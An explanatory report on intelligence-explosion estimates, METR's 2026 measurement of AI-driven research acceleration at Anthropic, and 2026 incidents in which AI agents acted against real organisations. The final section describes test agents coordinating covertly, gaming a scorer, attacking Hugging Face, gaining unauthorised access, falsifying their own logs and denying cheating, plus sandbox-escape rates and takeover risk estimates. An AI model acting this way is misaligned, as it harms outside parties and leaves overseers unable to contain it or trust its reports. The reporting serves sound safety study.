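Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past gains in software with growth in the number of people working on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated *r* at 0.83 for computer chess. The table includes these and two later estimates, one of them from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The ranges express uncertainty in different ways, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

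| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

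Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. That range comes from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software in such estimates may have depended on bigger computers. An explosion driven by software alone would happen without hardware growth, so the true *r* could be lower. Ho and Whitfill also measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

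Davidson and Houlden try to correct for such problems one at a time. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen over time. Each step is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses. Without the first doubling, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

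Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast AI progress could accelerate after full automation. If *r* stayed the same and nothing else slowed it, progress would reach ten times its present pace in about a year and a half.

This calculation uses an average *λ* of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* and a *λ* of 1, reaching ten times today's pace takes about two years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from adding a huge AI workforce.

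### Two conditions instead of one

In models with a single measure of software, quantity and quality are interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work each unit of computing power produces. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

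The efficiency returns compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about every nine months and that staff numbers grow slightly more slowly. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace.

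Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From how long METR's test tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting capability returns, which describe how quickly AI raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research, are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

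Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them, and only the capability returns exceeded 1 in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence and that evidence is weak. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

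Estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. One, based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. For another, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain would give efficiency returns of only about 0.1. That figure covers training, not the cost of running AI researchers, and it stops before many recent advances. Still, because so much of the gain depended on scale, past progress on ever larger computers may be a poor guide to progress on a fixed number of them.

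### How large an explosion could be

The value of *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume this makes software progress only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, partly because the extra researchers would still have to share the same computers.

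Chan and colleagues suggest that the workforce could be much larger. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That would equal 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

A large initial speed-up could produce a burst of progress even if *r* is below 1. Suppose software has been doubling in efficiency every three months and AI then makes progress eight times as fast, so the next doubling takes 11 days. With an *r* of 0.8 and no loss from duplicated work, progress slows to its old pace after 12 doublings, which take about 14 months instead of three years.

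Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient before reaching its limits. They base this partly on a comparison with people, who learn from far less computation than they expect such an AI's training to need. As software approaches the limits, *r* falls to zero. The simulation gives these approximate probabilities:

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
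|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden consider 30 years of progress in one year unlikely without a major new approach to AI. They describe their model as a rough calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

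The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has a faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland relied less on *r* and more on how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. They estimated that a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times as fast.

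In one group's median forecast, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligent AI research in about eight months, and to superintelligence in every intellectual field about five months later. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would be about ten years of progress in 13 months, and give roughly a 20 percent chance that progress would be even faster. Much of the difference comes from how large a speed-up each group expects from better AI researchers. Nobody has observed a speed-up close to 417-fold.

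### Experiments, data and tasks that only people can do

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions give thinking and experiments equal weight, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, 900 times as much thinking makes research at most 30 times as productive. After allowing for duplicated work, they get a speed-up of about 15 times. Under this assumption, a shortage of computing power slows research but doesn't set an upper limit on its speed.

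If thinking could not replace experiments at all, computing power would limit how much AI could speed up its own research, since extra researchers would be useless once every computer was busy. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves. They would reduce the computing power needed for each experiment, but they would also make the leading models larger in effective terms, so a test at the new scale would use as much computing power as before.

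Researchers can save some of this compute by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating, as they already do with scaling laws. AI might find better ways to do this, but some ideas work only at large scale. Nobody knows how much more compute useful experiments will need, and this uncertainty could matter more than the difference between an *r* of 1.1 and one of 1.4. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, so even the simulations with both returns above 1 do not show that an explosion is possible.

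Tasks that only people can do create another limit. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most

(1 − *α*)<sup>−1/(1−*σ*)</sup>,

where *α* is the share of tasks AI can do and *σ* measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If *σ* is 0 and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370-fold. The last tenth of the work could therefore be a severe obstacle or a minor one, depending on a number that Tadepalli takes from broader economic models because nobody has measured it well for AI research.

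AI may also keep reducing the share of work that people have to do. In a July 2026 paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled automated research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that fast enough automation in both could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Progress could therefore accelerate while people are still needed, but it remains unclear whether real tasks will become automatable quickly enough.

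Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers now rely more on problems whose answers a computer can check, so that models can learn from their own attempts. This suits AI research, where an AI can change a program and see whether it runs better, more than it suits fields such as biology, where results may take weeks and cost a lot. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is far better at AI research than at other intellectual work, a possibility Chalmers raised in 2010.

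### The time each generation takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and equations for continuous growth leave out this delay. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University defines the generation time as the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop. He shows that the generation time determines whether growth can approach infinity in finite time.

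Suppose a system with ability *A* improves by *A*<sup>2</sup> per generation, starting from an ability of 1. If it improves continuously, its ability becomes infinite by the end of the first generation. If each improvement becomes available only when a generation is complete, ability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four generations, or one year if each generation lasts three months. This growth is still extremely fast, but ability stays finite at every date.

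Growth can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. The sum is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's example of computers that speed up their own designers, but it grows without limit if successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly stop falling at some point, since most ways of improving AI require some minimum amount of time.

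He thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers and shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would continue at a high but constant rate, then slow as the technology approached its limits. People could not tell the eventual outcome from a short period of accelerating growth. For example, if an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued.

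Developers can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run. More efficient algorithms could also shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some software progress goes towards faster training, and their broad conclusions remained the same.

Training time affects both the overall speed of progress and how much each new model improves on the last. If AI made ten years of progress in a year and developers released a new model every three months, each model would be two and a half years ahead of the last at the old pace, which is nearly the gap between GPT-3.5 and o3. Long training runs would slow overall progress, but each new system would differ more from the one developers had just tested. Frequent updates would make the steps smaller but leave less time to study each one.

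### Fast growth or sudden arrival

None of these models predicts that AGI will arrive suddenly. They produce fast growth from smooth improvements, and only once AI already does much or all of the research. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they leave out radical new approaches to AI, so their results cannot rule out the kind of new learning method Byrnes expects, which would depend little on existing trends.

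AGI could still arrive very soon after the first AI that automates AI research. Such a system might be poor at many other kinds of intellectual work, so it would not yet count as AGI. If it then made several years of progress in a few months, the developer would have earlier systems to study but little time to learn from them.

People outside the company might have even less warning. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research systems internally and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. AGI that arrived gradually for the developer could then seem sudden to governments and rival companies, which would see it only after the intermediate systems had helped to build it.

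## Acceleration measured inside AI companies, 2026

Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI-assisted research at Anthropic. They got an unusually close look for outsiders, examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the extra speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had moved up their dates for superhuman AI.

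### How METR measured the speed-up

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models.

The main measure that METR could publish was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives these estimates of the recent pace compared with the earlier one:

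| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| With the newest internal models | About 1.9 times |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |

The newest internal models raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Their scores keep rising faster than the old trend, which favours a steeper line over a single step. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to the old rate. At twice the old pace, a year's work puts a developer one year ahead of its previous trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts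 required for a discontinuity.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret because other developers may have sped up less than Anthropic, and because adding models can change the scale of the index, which rates tests and models together. All the figures mainly concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that they may not carry over to more complicated work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem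 before they answer. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos to human researchers. A faster-rising index on its own is therefore weak evidence of AI's role, and METR's case depends on other evidence, most of which is secret.

### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted version would not necessarily settle the matter.

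Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of fast progress could attract both investors and regulators, so it was unclear whether such evidence would benefit the company overall.

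The assessment also changed how Anthropic's earlier statements look. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

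METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A government relying only on public statements would have learned this about three months after the company privately thought it possible.

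### How much of the research AI does

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work they have automated. By Anthropic's measure, the share of research and development tasks that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is a very fast rise, but two measurements are not enough to predict what comes next. By January 2027, the share would reach 51 percent if it gained another 25 percentage points, or 92 percent if it followed an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two measurements.

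OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A project that requires both kinds of work can go no faster than its staff can finish what the agents get wrong. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the agents' improvement if staff gave them harder work as they got better, and overstates it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

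Even a large gain in one kind of work adds only modestly to overall progress. Suppose AI lets researchers write eight times as much code, and coding used to be half of their job. In a common economic model, their total output rises to 2.8 times its previous level, the square root of eight. If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them grows no faster than before, algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. If better algorithms used to supply half of AI progress and larger training runs the other half, AI as a whole improves 1.3 times as fast.

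Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons in the opposite direction, from the doubled pace to the labour it would require. Training runs did not grow faster than before, so better algorithms must have supplied all the extra speed, and they would have to be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, then squares it because labour is only one of two equally important inputs. By this calculation, AI must have made research labour 4 to 9 times as productive. Since faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, her estimate for October is roughly tenfold. Such a gain is worth more than ten times as many staff, because each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day.

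Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelvefold. This somewhat supports Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The tenfold estimate is also much higher than an earlier one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the spring of 2026, guessed that AI was making research labour at Anthropic about 1.55 times as fast. It calculated that a fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which is broadly consistent with Cotra's reasoning. Either AI's effect on research labour grew from about 1.55-fold to about tenfold in roughly half a year, or at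 least one of the estimates is badly wrong. If AI explains less of the doubled pace than METR thinks, the gain in labour could be much lower than tenfold.

### When a doubled pace becomes an explosion

A developer's progress can double in speed once and then stay at the new pace. Suppose its best score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28. If the pace stays at 28, the developer reaches every later level in half the time. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would instead keep rising, perhaps to 56 points a year and then 112.

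Cotra explains why even keeping progress at a steady doubled pace requires more and more help from AI. If each doubling of software efficiency requires twice as much cumulative research, and efficiency doubles every four months instead of every twelve, then cumulative research must also double every four months. Companies cannot hire fast enough to do that, so AI has to supply the additional research. An explosion would require AI's contribution to grow even faster.

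Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the new evidence shows about each:

1. Better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before. The recent gain on the index amounted to about two years of ordinary progress, and he would not have expected it to add so much labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without extra computing power. But the result doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Nor does it test whether much progress depends on algorithms that work only at larger scales.
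3. More effort produces better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger too, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

The argument still partly holds if AI did not cause the speed-up. If ordinary research produced twice the usual progress without much help from AI, then research effort yields more progress than people thought, and the third stage must be stronger, unless some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, rose sharply. Davidson takes the evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards, though he says of the explosion that "It could still go either way."

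METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A direct test would be to repeat the measurement while computing power grows at a steady rate. If the pace settled at about twice the old one, that would suggest diminishing returns, while a pace five times the old one would suggest a strengthening feedback loop. Smaller changes would be hard to detect because METR's current range is 1.3 to 3. The measurements may also become less reliable when they are most needed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly available models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

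### Who changed their forecasts

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point where a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

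METR's assessment had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI explains about 80 percent of the speed-up, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model.

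All the update's authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the one who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

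| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

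The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most use data from Anthropic. The last one also relies on a model that had just been seriously wrong. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure corrects the result for November 2026, but those runs may match for the wrong reason. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. The group looked for the cause of the model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

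Mowshowitz objected that many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same trend. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. He also warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

Christiano's change of view is especially relevant because he had made the main case against sudden arrival. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. Christiano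 heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

If superintelligence came in 2027 and the economy then grew explosively, Christiano's 2018 prediction about world output would fail, since output has not been growing nearly fast enough for a four-year doubling to come first. Other parts of his earlier view would still hold. He had always allowed for a short final stage, and the systems now doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI are the kind of useful forerunners he expected. He seems to have overestimated how much these forerunners would change the wider economy before the final stage.

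### Why some researchers remain doubtful

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that a software intelligence explosion will follow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the evidence for one is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. METR's result does little to weaken this objection, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing throughout the period. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo agree that a 20 percent chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

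The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) on September 27, more than a month before METR's assessment. It appeared on the blog of the economist Noah Smith, who introduced Naam as someone who had foreseen the fall in solar and battery prices well before most people. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent. At the time, the public had little evidence from unreleased models, and the scores of released ones were still compatible with a single jump. METR's assessment makes a single jump a weaker explanation of those scores, but a doubled pace does not refute Naam's conclusion, for the reasons Davidson gives. Smith has come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

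Some doubts come from everyday experience. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work all day and sees nothing like the progress people describe. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He had also asked Christiano why growth in AI revenue was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is an imperfect test because AI companies use their strongest models internally before selling them. But if the gains were as general as the index suggests, customers should notice them once those models come out.

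In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is a transformative technology and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before a better model can help it treat more patients. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap matters for interpreting METR's measurement, which mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. Choosing which research problem is worth a year of computing power is much closer to an open-ended task.

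Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow adoption is persuasive for the use of AI in the economy, and it helps explain why Christiano's prediction about world output may fail. It is less reassuring about control, because an AI company already has the computers and staff to use a new model at once, and can change its own procedures much faster than a hospital system can. A hostile system would not need permission from the organisations that are slow to adopt it. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of matching or controlling. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient to AI's harms, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

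Erdil and Kokotajlo have made predictions for 2027 that differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed and can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store.

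## What control failures before AGI show, 2026

In 2022, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that researchers could learn from failures in weaker systems before the first critical try. By the summer of 2026, they had such failures to study. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had each disclosed that AI agents acted against real companies or people during security tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

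In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do.

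Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on an internal service. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon learned how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

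The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag.

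Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, more than 90 percent took part, though OpenAI found some that refused.

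Carlsmith had described two years earlier the danger that several AIs might take over by working together. One of the main defences is to prevent them from coordinating, but here agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves within hours. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of a single research model, so they probably shared the same faults.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. All the false entries they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. But people need accurate records to learn from a failure.

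OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the inquiry would not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more research, people could lose the expertise they need to find and fix such problems.

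### Milder incidents

Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. All four happened during exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The models worked alone, kept to the assigned exercise and did not try to hide what they had done.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until they gave it unambiguous proof. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test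 software kept it running, and it eventually broke into another organisation's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

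Smaller violations were common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested at least sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs, and the models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards.

### What developers have learned

On a hopeful reading, these failures came at a good time, when systems were capable enough to fail in revealing ways but too weak to do lasting damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

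Researchers traced some of the failures to causes they could change. OpenAI had not monitored the models' written reasoning during the ExploitGym tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

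Anthropic found a probable contributing cause in how it trained Mythos 5. It had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because staff found the model more usable without them. It now calls this a mistake. Researchers took a half-trained version of the model and trained it with more of these exercises. Its average score for reasoning its way to a convenient conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Christiano expected weaker systems to make this kind of experiment possible.

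AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1 it could resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

But the failures were harder to see than this suggests. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more across the industry. Delays of weeks or months are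 tolerable only while the damage is small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet.

### Better results from newer models

Anthropic simulated the incidents and ran older and newer models through the simulations. The table shows the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action during a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) during ordinary programming work. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

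| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox fell fairly steadily, except in Mythos 5. Results from the hacking exercise are less encouraging, because Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement was therefore a recovery from one unusually bad model. The exact rates are uncertain because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

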